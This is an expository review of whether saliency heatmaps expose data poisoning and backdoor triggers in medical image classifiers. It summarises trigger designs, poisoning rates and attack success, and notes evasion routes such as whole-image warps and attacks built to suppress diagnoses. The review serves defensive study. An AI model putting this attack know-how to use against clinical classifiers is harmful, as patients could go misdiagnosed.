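Grad-CAM, which is widely used in medical imaging, assigns credit to the maps produced by a late convolutional layer instead of to pixels. Each of these maps records how strongly one learned feature is present in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each map Aᵏ a weight equal to the average slope of the class score S over its Z cells:

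αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values replaced by zero:

L = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose a layer has two maps with two cells each, (4, 0) and (1, 3), and their weights are 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted sums are 1.8 and −0.6. Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero, so the heatmap shows 1.8 in the first cell and nothing in the second. It therefore omits evidence against the class. In a classifier with a single output for "abnormal", that means all the evidence that a film is normal. The user has to run Grad-CAM on the negated score, −S, to see that evidence.

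The map is coarse. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells. In ResNet50 with an input of 224 by 224 pixels, it has 7 by 7, so each cell is about 5 cm wide on a 35 cm film. Software enlarges this grid smoothly, which makes the heatmap look more detailed than it is. The user can choose an earlier layer with smaller cells, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting maps were much worse at distinguishing classes.

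*When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for an educational challenge run by the medical-imaging society MICCAI, shows how much this coarseness can matter. It trains a small classifier on children's chest X-rays, 64 pixels wide, with a bright 8-by-8 square in one corner if the label is "pneumonia" and in the opposite corner if it is "normal". The classifier correctly classified every test film with a square and 67% of those without one. On one marked pneumonia film, occlusion placed almost all its credit on the square, Integrated Gradients 57%, the plain gradient 26% and Grad-CAM 2%. The square covers 1.6% of the image, so Grad-CAM did little better than spreading its credit evenly. Occlusion had an advantage because its patch was also 8 by 8, and someone searching for an unknown mark would not know what size to use.

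### Deletion and insertion curves

Developers need some way to judge a heatmap without knowing what the correct one looks like. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those that the heatmap ranks as most important, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the ranking is right, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good heatmap gives a fast rise and a large area. (These areas are unrelated to the AUC that measures a classifier's performance.)

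Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a 0.9 probability of disease. Removing a quarter of the pixels at a time, starting with those one heatmap scores highest, lowers the probability to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With another heatmap, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The areas under the two probability curves are about 0.33 and 0.65, and a smaller area is better, so the first heatmap is better by this test.

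Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced a heatmap method, RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the class's average probability when that pixel was visible. They compared RISE with three other methods on ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet50. One of the three was LIME, which hides random groups of pixels and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

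| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best on both tests, but it has some advantage because it finds important pixels by hiding parts of the image, and the tests check those pixels in much the same way.

The tests also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if an oval region appears first on a plain background, a classifier may recognise a balloon. Images with replaced pixels are unlike the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the classifier's score may fall for that reason alone. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the replacements that remove information most effectively also make the image unnatural sooner. The insertion test begins with an unnatural image,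 so it favours heatmaps that quickly restore a natural-looking one.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends the deletion test because the first steps of deletion stay close to the real image. It also reports that deletion favours sharp heatmaps, while insertion favours more spread-out ones. A developer who uses only one of these tests may therefore be choosing a heatmap as much for its sharpness or spread as for its accuracy.

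The MICCAI tutorial deleted pixels from a pneumonia film by replacing them with mid-grey, which was not a neutral replacement for its classifier. The deletion area was 0.998 for the plain gradient and 0.997 for Grad-CAM, so the probability of pneumonia must have stayed close to 1 until nearly the whole image was grey. Apparently the classifier gave even a blank grey image a high probability of pneumonia, perhaps because 74% of its training films had that label. The tutorial also used grey as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, so that heatmap accounts only for the difference between the film's score and the score of a blank image that the classifier already labelled "pneumonia".

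### What a heatmap could show about poisoning

A heatmap shows which parts of one image affected one output, so it can expose poisoning that makes a classifier use a part of the image with no medical meaning. If a heatmap attributes a "normal" result mostly to a patch in the corner of a film, something is wrong, because nothing in that corner is evidence of health. Such errors also happen without an attacker. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) cites networks that partly relied on the "L" and "R" markers that label the patient's left and right sides. But to find a backdoor this way, someone has to make a heatmap of a film that contains the trigger, and for the output that the trigger affects. A classifier for fourteen diseases has fourteen heatmaps to check for every film.

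Poisoning can also change a classifier's outputs without changing which parts of the image it uses. In an extreme case, an attacker swaps every label in the training set, and the network learns to give each film a score of −z instead of z. The magnitude of the gradient at each pixel stays the same, so the plain gradient heatmap is identical. It still highlights the pneumonia, even though the classifier now labels the film as normal.

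Partial label flipping can have the same effect. If an attacker relabels 30% of the diseased films as healthy, a network that learned the new labels perfectly would give each film 0.7 times the probability of disease that a network trained on the correct labels would give, and so miss some of the disease. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values for that probability would also be multiplied by 0.7 at every pixel. Most software stretches each heatmap to fill the full range of colours, so the two networks' heatmaps would look identical. A real network doesn't learn labels this exactly, and memorising false ones might change its heatmaps in other ways. But the poisoning can cause missed diagnoses without any such change.

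Adversarial poisoning that reverses the meaning of a faint texture is less clear-cut. The classifier may use the texture in the same places as before but count it as evidence for the opposite class. It may also rely on the texture more heavily, which could change the heatmap. Even then, the heatmap would show only that the area had become more important, because the texture is too faint to see.

A heatmap also can't show what the training data contained. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that give the same output for every possible image should get the same attributions, even if their weights differ. Integrated Gradients has this property. Suppose one network learned to use a hospital's watermark by accident and another learned it from an attacker's images. If the two give the same output for every image, their Integrated Gradients heatmaps will match too, and someone would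 have to examine the training images to find out which network was poisoned.

Even a perfectly accurate heatmap would have these limits. Wienholt and colleagues built a classifier that divides a film into 64 patches, scores each separately and averages the scores, so each patch's contribution is known exactly. It performed about as well as a standard network (AUC 0.907 against 0.908). Its most highlighted point fell inside a radiologist's outline of the abnormality 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the standard network. But a patch's score doesn't show which feature inside the patch produced it, or whether the classifier learned that feature from correct labels.

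## Do heatmaps reveal a planted trigger?

Heatmaps can reveal a trigger that is a small mark in a place with no medical meaning, provided that the image being explained contains the mark and the heatmap method is suitable. They do worse when the trigger is spread over the whole image. Heatmaps are better suited to backdoors than to other kinds of poisoning, because a trigger often has a location and the researchers who planted it can check whether the heatmap highlights the right pixels. None of the experiments below measured how often a heatmap would alert someone who did not already know about the trigger.

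### A black dot on a chest X-ray

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH chest X-rays. They added a trigger, a black square one to four pixels wide, to 40% of the training images and relabelled those images as showing one chosen disease and none of the other thirteen. They trained each version of the network four times, from different random starting points.

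An attack counted as successful if the network gave the chosen disease a probability of at least 0.9 on a triggered film that did not show it. At the best point in training, the success rate was at least 99.7% for every trigger size. The AUC on clean films, pooled over all fourteen diseases, was 0.824 to 0.851, against 0.846 for a clean control, so a test on clean films would not have exposed the backdoor.

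These success rates are somewhat inflated because each is the highest value reached during training. By the same measure, the clean control had a "success" rate of 27% with no trigger involved, and its results varied widely between runs. With a three-pixel trigger in the centre of the image, the lowest success rate at any point in training was 67%. One-pixel and two-pixel triggers gave even less consistent results. Still, the attack clearly worked, even when the trigger appeared at random places in the image.

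Few insiders could alter 40% of a training set, but they probably wouldn't need to. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) put a patch on 150 photographs, 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the attack still had a 100% success rate.

Nwadike and colleagues then made Grad-CAM heatmaps of one film, with and without the trigger, after 1, 4 and 12 passes through the training data. The heatmap was centred on the lungs in the clean film, and adding the trigger shifted it towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. Grad-CAM maps from a layer in the middle of the network located the trigger more precisely, especially early in training. They explain this by saying that a few black pixels are a simple feature, which earlier layers can detect. This is plausible, but someone who didn't know about the trigger would have had little reason to look at a middle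 layer, since maps from earlier layers are worse at distinguishing classes.

Nwadike and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are "indispensable" for clinical systems because they can locate backdoors. One film is weak evidence for this, and they report no detection rate. It's therefore unknown how many triggered films would have visibly shifted the heatmap, or how many clean films also have a heatmap centred on the breastbone. They were also able to compare the same film with and without the trigger, whereas a radiologist would have only the triggered version and would have to decide whether its heatmap looked wrong.

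A heatmap centred on the breastbone would look reasonable if the attacker had chosen enlarged heart, one of the fourteen diseases in the NIH collection, because part of the heart lies behind the breastbone on a frontal chest X-ray. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test triggers placed where a doctor would expect to see signs of the disease.

The trigger was also far too small for the final-layer map to isolate. If the input was 224 pixels wide, each cell of that map covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a three-by-three-pixel trigger fills less than 1% of a cell. The heatmap can show a reader the right part of the chest, but the reader would still have to find nine black pixels there.

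### Brain scans and skin photographs

In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) compared three kinds of trigger and three heatmap methods. They trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights on data that was about 10% poisoned. Two of the triggers, in brain MRI scans, made the network classify tumour-free scans as showing a tumour. The third, in photographs of skin, made it classify a harmless spot as malignant.

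The heatmap methods were the plain gradient, input×gradient and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a sharpened version of the gradient, so it keeps only the areas that both highlight.

| Trigger | Attack success | Plain gradient | Input×gradient | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black background of a brain scan made one grey level brighter | 100% | Highlighted the background | Highlighted other areas | Highlighted other areas |
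| Smooth distortion of a whole brain scan | 96% | Noisy test curves | Noisy test curves | Noisy test curves |
| Pen marks on the skin | 96% | Highlighted the marks | Highlighted the marks | Highlighted the marks |

Of these experiments, the one with pen marks is the clearest success for heatmaps. Doctors had drawn the marks on the skin for their own purposes, so the trigger was already in the data. Nikulins and colleagues took 335 photographs with pen marks, 294 of which showed harmless spots, and labelled them all malignant. The trained network classified a marked but harmless spot as malignant with 100% confidence. All three heatmaps highlighted the ink, and none highlighted the spot itself. Anyone looking at these maps could tell that something was wrong, since ink is not a sign of cancer.

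A person can't see the brightened background, but the plain gradient map exposed it. A defender using either of the other methods would have missed it. Nikulins and colleagues don't explain why input×gradient failed, but the likely reason is that it gives dark pixels little credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a background pixel one grey level above black has a value of about 0.004, while a mid-grey pixel in the brain has a value of about 0.5. If both have the same gradient, the plain gradient map weights them equally, but input×gradient gives the brain pixel about 128 times as much credit.

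The plain gradient map also highlighted parts of the background in a scan with a real tumour and no trigger. Nikulins and colleagues take this as a clear sign of the backdoor. If they are right, a hospital could find some backdoors without having a triggered image. But they show no map from a clean network for comparison, so the highlighted background is only a reason for suspicion. Gradient maps usually contain scattered specks, and a clean network might also respond to changes in the background, because a bright area outside the head would be unlike anything in its training data.

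The distortion shifted the scan's pixels by small, smoothly varying distances. It had no separate location and affected the tissue that the network examines for tumours. Nikulins and colleagues suggest that this overlap made the trigger's influence hard to separate from the anatomy's. They also note that a person can see the distortion more easily than the brightened background, although the heatmaps revealed it less well.

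Nikulins and colleagues tested the maps with deletion and insertion curves, averaged over 25 images for each trigger. These curves are weaker evidence than the maps, partly because there were so few images and partly because the researchers chose whichever replacement for the deleted pixels gave the best results: black for the background trigger, noise for the distortion and white for the pen marks. Replacing brightened background pixels with black removes the trigger exactly. A defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't make such an informed choice.

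Replacing deleted pixels with white was a poor choice for the skin photographs because the network classified a completely white image as malignant with 100% confidence. Deleting pixels therefore eventually pushed the network towards the answer being tested. The MICCAI tutorial had the same problem with its grey replacement.

Nikulins and colleagues conclude that explanation methods reveal the brightened background more easily than pen marks. Their heatmaps suggest the opposite, since all three methods found the pen marks and only one found the background. They based their conclusion on the curves, but the heatmaps seem a better guide to what a person checking the network would notice.

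### Scoring heatmaps against known triggers

Several groups have used backdoors to test heatmap methods on many images at once. They plant a trigger, make heatmaps of triggered images, and measure how well the highlighted area matches it. One measure is the overlap, also called intersection over union:

overlap = area in both the highlighted region and the trigger / area in either

Intersection over union ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If a trigger measures 20 by 20 pixels and the highlighted region is a 40-by-40 square that contains it, the score is 400/1,600 = 0.25. A low score can therefore mean that the map missed the trigger or highlighted too large an area around it.

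A second measure separates these cases by replacing every pixel in the highlighted region with the corresponding pixel from the clean version of the image and checking whether the classifier returns to its original answer. An oversized region passes as long as it covers the trigger.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, applied both measures to seven heatmap methods and 36 backdoored networks trained on ImageNet photographs. No method was best for every network. In one example, a bright yellow square in the corner of a photograph of a harvester made the network classify the image as a tench, a kind of fish, but the heatmap highlighted some hay.

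The same method can also succeed on one network and fail on another. Lin and colleagues put a 20-by-20 square in the corner of the image, then replaced the region that Grad-CAM highlighted. This restored the correct answer for all the test images with ResNet-50, but for only 63% with VGG-16 and 49% with AlexNet, two older networks. With the older two, Grad-CAM often highlighted only a small part of the trigger.

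In *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) repeated this kind of test on chest X-rays. They used a public collection of 21,165 films in four classes: normal, COVID-19, lung opacity and viral pneumonia. They trained VGG-16 networks on data that was 10% poisoned, using eleven triggers. Eight were grey squares or circles, and three were patches of pixels computed with the fast gradient sign method. Every attack succeeded on more than 95% of triggered films, while accuracy on clean films averaged 93.4%, compared with 94.0% without poisoning.

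The table gives the average overlap for five of the eleven triggers. The small triggers are 20 pixels wide and the large one is 60, on images 299 pixels wide. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Ablation removes fixed groups of pixels, one group at a time.

| Method | Small square, corner | Large square, corner | Small square, centre | Small circle, random place | Small computed patch, random place |
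|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Ablation | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Guided backpropagation had the highest overlap for seven of the eleven triggers, and Grad-CAM had the lowest for seven.

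Grad-CAM did poorly partly because its maps were coarse, but also because they often missed at least part of the trigger. Replacing the pixels it highlighted restored the original answer on only 22% of films with the small square in the centre, compared with 88% for LIME, and on 21% of films with the small circle in the corner, compared with 99% for LIME. If the maps had only been too large, replacing those pixels would still have removed the trigger. Grad-CAM might do better on other kinds of network, as it did on ResNet-50 for Lin and colleagues, so these results don't contradict the shift that Nwadike and colleagues saw with a DenseNet-121.

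A method's success also depended on where the trigger was. Ablation restored the original answer on 96% of films when the small square was in the corner, but on 11% when the same square was in the centre. LIME did well on most triggers, but the pixels it highlighted barely overlapped the randomly placed circle. Replacing those pixels still restored the original answer on 81% of films. These two results are hard to reconcile, and one of the figures may be an error.

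As the square trigger in the corner grew from 20 to 60 pixels wide, the share of films repaired using the plain gradient fell from 68% to 20%. Lin and colleagues saw a possible cause on VGG-16, where the gradient highlighted only the edges of a large trigger, so the repair left enough of it behind to activate the backdoor.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, similarly found that making a watermark more visible in photographs didn't make it easier for the methods to locate. They measured the share of the watermark's pixels that fell among the pixels each method ranked highest. They suggest that a network learns an obvious trigger with only slight changes to its weights, so the trigger affects the gradients less. The share of poisoned images also made little difference, so Nwadike's 40% may not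 have made the trigger easier to find.

In the same tests, methods that score individual pixels, such as the gradient and Integrated Gradients, generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method. But the results changed with settings that users seldom think about. Gradient methods did better when the map showed only the size of each gradient, not its sign. Grad-CAM worked better on the final probability, while Integrated Gradients worked better on the score before it was converted to a probability. Two people could therefore apply the same method to the same X-ray with different settings and disagree about whether it contained a trigger.

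Yang and colleagues also tested invisible triggers that differed from image to image. The pixel-level methods located these triggers well in small images. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of this test because replacing random pixels was enough to disable the triggers in larger images, so a good heatmap had no advantage over a random one. Chest X-rays are closer in size to ImageNet photographs, so it is uncertain whether the result from small images applies to them.

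All of this work measures whether a map highlights a trigger that the researchers already know is there. Sun and colleagues call their repair measure the "trigger detection rate", but every image they scored had a trigger, so a method couldn't raise a false alarm. The repair also requires a clean copy of the same image, which a hospital would not have. A hospital that had one could find the trigger by subtracting one image from the other.

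### Triggers without a location

A trigger can be a texture or distortion that covers the whole image, which can make it hard to see in a heatmap. Suppose the trigger raises the score for a disease by 3, and the heatmap method divides that increase evenly among the pixels responsible. If the trigger is a 20-by-20 square, each of its 400 pixels gets a credit of 0.0075. If it covers all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, each gets roughly 0.00006, about 1/125 as much. The credit for the real anatomy could easily hide such a small amount.

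*Poisoned Lung* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, planted three kinds of trigger in classifiers trained on the NIH chest X-rays: a patch of pixels, a smooth warp, and a pattern added to the image's spatial frequencies. The classifiers kept their high overall performance. A defence that shrinks each image and pads its borders stopped only some of the attacks. The warp and the frequency pattern affect the whole film, so only the patch has a definite location for a heatmap to highlight. The thesis therefore adds to the evidence that attackers of chest X-ray classifiers can use triggers that are harder to see in a heatmap.

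Warps can still leave traces inside the network. Tajalli and colleagues found that triggers that barely changed the image were often detectable in the network's internal features or its weights, but detecting them there requires tools other than heatmaps.

A heatmap might also reveal a trigger by what it leaves out. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that checks based on differences between areas of an image struggle with triggers blended over the whole image. It reports that active triggers, whether local or blended, draw the network's attention almost entirely away from the image's normal features. The pen-mark maps fit this description, since they gave no weight to the spot on the skin. A pneumonia heatmap that did not highlight the lungs would be suspicious, whatever it highlighted instead. But a warp bends the lungs, so the heatmap could still highlight them when the warp determined the classifier's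 answer.

The brightened background in the brain scans covered a large part of the image, yet the plain gradient exposed it because nothing in the background should affect the diagnosis. Detection seems to depend mostly on whether the trigger is somewhere the reader knows to be irrelevant. A large trigger outside the body could therefore be easier to notice than a small one inside the lung.

It is easier to tell where a heatmap should be centred on a photograph than on a chest X-ray. In *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of clean photographs were centred on the main object, such as a traffic sign, and a trigger shifted them towards the patch or scattered them around it. Anyone can see whether a map is centred on a traffic sign, but disease can appear in many parts of a chest X-ray, and judging whether the map highlights the right one takes training.

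### Finding a triggered film

Finding a backdoor this way usually requires a heatmap of a triggered film. If a share q of films are triggered and staff check n heatmaps chosen at random, the chance that they see at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one film in 1,000 is triggered, staff who check 300 heatmaps have a 26% chance of seeing one from a triggered film. They would have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Other warnings would be unlikely at that rate. When Nwadike and colleagues mixed triggered films into their test set at one in 1,000, the best AUC was 0.852, as good as on clean films alone. It was 0.847 at one in 100 and fell to 0.761 only at one in ten.

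The training set is a better place to look, because triggered images are usually more common there. If 10% of the training images are poisoned, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 0.3% are poisoned, which was enough for the CIFAR-10 patch, the chance falls to 9%, and the sample would need about 1,000 images to reach a 95% chance. A hospital that bought its classifier from a vendor may not have the training images.

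The attacker's aim also affects what staff would see. Nwadike and Nikulins both trained their networks to report a disease that wasn't there. Such a false alarm draws attention to the film, and probably to its heatmap. An attacker who wanted patients to go untreated would instead train the network to give low scores to films with the trigger. Software that shows heatmaps only for the diseases it reports would then give the doctor no heatmap to examine.

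Even when a hospital has a film that contains the trigger, the result depends on the explanation method, which the hospital has to choose before it knows what the trigger looks like. The plain gradient was the right choice for the brain scans, and guided backpropagation was for most of the triggers in the COVID-19 films. Sun and colleagues also tested methods on two X-ray films with marks left by static electricity. LIME best matched a person's outline of the marks on one film, and Guided Grad-CAM on the other.

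Instead of choosing one method, a hospital could run several on every film and investigate whenever any of them highlighted something odd. This would find more triggers but also flag more clean films. Suppose the combined check flagged 90% of triggered films and 5% of clean ones, and one film in 1,000 was triggered. Only about one flagged film in 56 would contain a trigger. Both percentages are invented because the experiments give no real ones. The rate for clean films is particularly uncertain, since ordinary networks also rely on irrelevant details such as side markers, and their heatmaps can look odd without any attack.

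## Can explanations reveal damage that has no trigger?

Explanations can reveal some damage that has no trigger, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for triggers. A general loss of accuracy is not tied to a fixed place in the image, and a weakened classifier may still rely on the lungs. One experiment used features computed from explanations to separate clean chest X-ray classifiers from ones trained on flipped labels. But two clean classifiers can produce different heatmaps, so a difference suggests poisoning only if it is larger than the amount by which clean classifiers usually differ.

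### Heatmaps of a model trained on false labels

Label flipping adds no mark for a heatmap to highlight, so any trace is most likely to appear in the heatmaps of the mislabelled training films. To fit a false label, a network has to memorise details of that particular film, and the heatmap might highlight them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested this idea on photographs. They trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, then trained it again with 10% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on test images fell from 94% to 88%. For mislabelled training photographs, they compared the heatmaps from this second network with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The heatmaps looked alike with every method they tried, scoring between 0.73 and 0.99 on structural similarity, a measure of visual likeness on which identical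 images score 1. The same methods did highlight the background when the researchers had placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest.

This is the most direct evidence that heatmaps miss label flipping, but it has two weaknesses. The network matched only 93.2% of its training labels, so it may never have learned many of the false ones, in which case its heatmaps would not be expected to change much. Structural similarity can also be high when two heatmaps rank pixels very differently. Another experiment in the paper compared heatmaps of clothing pictures from two networks, one trained on clothing and one on handwritten digits. Their plain gradient maps had a structural similarity of 0.70, although their pixel rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.001. Software that compares heatmaps pixel by pixel might therefore find differences that a person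 would miss.

People did notice the damage, but mostly from the classifier's wrong predictions. Adebayo and colleagues showed 54 participants the predictions and heatmaps of several dog-breed classifiers and asked whether each was ready for sale. The participants rejected the one trained on false labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 out of 5, and overwhelmingly gave its wrong predictions as the reason. Someone who couldn't recognize those errors would have lacked that clue.

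### A detector for flipped labels on chest X-rays

A 2025 master's thesis applied the numerical approach to chest X-rays. Its author trained some classifiers on correct labels and others on flipped labels, then computed features from explanations of their outputs. The clean and poisoned models were clearly separated in a three-dimensional plot of these features. A second classifier, trained on the features, distinguished the two kinds of model with an AUC of 0.86.

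The thesis's abstract does not give the number of models, the share of labels flipped or the features used, and the result is hard to judge without them. If the second classifier scored whole models, ten clean and ten poisoned, an AUC of 0.86 would have a standard error of about 0.09. With a hundred of each, the standard error would be about 0.03. The share of flipped labels matters because an ordinary test on clean films would catch a large attack, so a detector based on explanations would be more valuable if it worked when only a few per cent of the labels were false.

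The thesis also tested a defence called friendly noise and found that it gave limited accuracy on chest X-rays. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, designed it to disrupt small perturbations in training images. For each image, they search for the largest noise, up to 16 grey levels per pixel, that barely changes the network's output. They add this noise to the image, along with fresh random noise on every pass through the data. A poisoner's perturbation has to be precise to work, so the added noise tends to spoil it without removing the features the network relies on most.

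On CIFAR-10, this defence worked well for networks trained from random weights. One attack perturbs 1% of the training images to make the network misclassify one chosen test image. The defence cut that attack's success rate from 75% to zero, and accuracy fell only from 93.50% to 91.52%. When the researchers froze a pretrained network and trained only a final layer, the defence cut another attack's success rate from 100% to 35%, but accuracy fell from 92.13% to 79.35%.

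Most medical developers start from a pretrained network, so the poor accuracy on X-rays in the thesis may have the same cause. Alternatively, the noise may hide faint signs of disease. Either way, friendly noise is poorly suited to defending against label flipping, because an image with a false label contains no perturbation to disrupt.

### How much do clean models differ?

Training a network involves chance. A number called the random seed determines, for example, the order of the training images and the starting values of any new layers. Two developers who use the same data and settings but different seeds get networks with different weights, though usually about the same accuracy.

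Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured how much this changes the explanations of chest X-ray classifiers. They took a pretrained DenseNet-121 and trained it several times to recognise oedema, or excess fluid, using films from a public collection called MIMIC-CXR. The models were about 75% accurate and differed only in their seeds. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to look at a SHAP map and say which of two models it came from. They defined the consistency of the explanations as

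C = 1 − average of 2 × |M − 0.5|

where M is the simple classifier's accuracy for a pair of models. If it can only guess, M is 0.5 and C is 1. If it is always right, C is 0. For SHAP, C was 0.33, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%. For Integrated Gradients it was 0.20, or about 90%. Combining three networks into one classifier barely helped. In the three films they show, the maps differed over the lungs and heart as well as in the background.

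The 83% may be too high. Watson and colleagues describe M as a training accuracy from cross-validation, so it is unclear whether they scored the simple classifier on maps it had already seen. If they did, memorisation could have raised the score, because each map has thousands of pixels. But even a much lower figure would mean that clean models leave recognisable traces in their heatmaps.

This can make a poisoning detector look better than it is. Suppose a researcher trains one clean and one poisoned classifier, makes a thousand heatmaps with each, then trains a detector on half of the heatmaps and tests it on the other half. The detector could do well by distinguishing the two networks, even if poisoning had no effect on heatmaps. To rule this out, the researcher has to train many clean and many poisoned models from different seeds, and test the detector on models whose heatmaps weren't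 used to train it. The thesis may have used this method, but its abstract doesn't include that detail.

A hospital that compares the heatmaps of successive versions of its classifier has the same problem. Suppose that, on average, 60% of the heatmap's credit falls inside the lungs, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between clean models. A new version scores 55%. The difference between two clean models has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7.1 points, so a fall of at least five points would happen by chance about 24% of the time. Making heatmaps of more films wouldn't help much, because the variation is between models.

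The hospital could measure this variation by repeating the update on trusted data with different seeds. Five runs would be too few. If five clean models had a standard deviation of five points, the true value could plausibly be from 3 to 14, while with twenty models the range would narrow to between 4 and 7. Each run also has to start from the same weights as the real update, since models that share a starting point may differ less than models trained separately. Watson's models all started from pretrained weights and still differed, but a hospital's updates may be much smaller than that training was.

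Some explanation methods add their own variation. *AtomEx* (2026) describes one that trains a second model to explain the classifier. Versions of this second model trained from three seeds located the evidence in the same places in an image, but on pictures of beagles they divided it into parts differently. A hospital using such a method would have to repeat the explanation as well as the classifier's training.

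Varying the seed isn't a sufficient control either. Poisoned models are usually less accurate than clean ones, and a detector might respond to the lower accuracy instead of the poisoning. The comparison should therefore include clean models that are equally inaccurate for another reason, such as training on fewer films. If the detector flags those too, it is an indirect test of accuracy. That could still be useful to a hospital with few trustworthy labels, because making a heatmap doesn't require knowing the right diagnosis, but a hospital with enough of them would do better to measure accuracy directly.

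Evasion attacks are easier to detect in this respect. Watson and Al Moubayed used explanations to detect adversarially altered chest X-rays in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*. In that setting, the defender can learn what the model's normal explanations look like and search for exceptions, but a defender with a poisoned model may never have seen a clean version of it.

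### Pooling explanations from many images

Another approach is to look for patterns across a single model's heatmaps, which requires no clean model for comparison. Researchers have developed several such methods, mostly to find triggers or accidental artefacts.

Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, tried to separate poisoned training images from clean ones. They made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed into it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the heatmaps of one class into two groups. Their distance measure ignores shifts and rotations, so two heatmaps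 that highlight the same sticker in different places count as similar.

They tested the method on German traffic signs. The attack added a three-by-three-pixel sticker to some "50 km/h" signs and relabelled them as "80 km/h". It succeeded every time, at every poisoning rate tested.

| Poisoned share of the "80 km/h" class | Poisoned images found | Clean images correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99.9% | 100% |
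| 15% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 0% | 53.9% |

The collapse at 2% probably happens because k-means always produces two groups, whether or not two kinds of image are present. With very few poisoned images, splitting the clean ones roughly in half gave a better fit than isolating the poisoned ones. For the same reason, the method can't show by itself that a class contains poison, and Schulth and colleagues assume that the defender already knows which class to suspect.

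Heatmap clustering works because the network classifies all the poisoned images as "80 km/h" based on the same sticker, so their heatmaps are alike. Randomly mislabelled X-rays have no common feature, and a network that memorises them may use a different detail of each one, so their heatmaps would probably be scattered among those of the clean X-rays. An attacker who relabelled a single disease as "normal" might be easier to catch, since the affected X-rays would share the signs of that disease. The traffic-sign experiments tested only triggers, not either of these cases.

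Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heatmaps without requiring the user to choose the number of groups in advance. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for it. The software makes a heatmap for every image in a dataset, measures how similar the heatmaps are, and links them in a network, with stronger links between more similar heatmaps. It then computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links. The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates how many nearly separate groups there are. For example, four heatmaps that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs, give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. The software also plots the heatmaps in two dimensions so that a person can look through each group.

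SpRAy is meant to find artefacts, such as a watermark that a network has learned to associate with one class, and researchers have used it to find systematic biases in networks trained on ImageNet. It should suit a chest X-ray classifier that relies on a hospital's watermark for some films and on the lungs for others. Label flipping would not create a separate group of heatmaps if the classifier still relied on the lungs. A person also has to interpret each group, and an unusual one might just come from films taken with a portable scanner.

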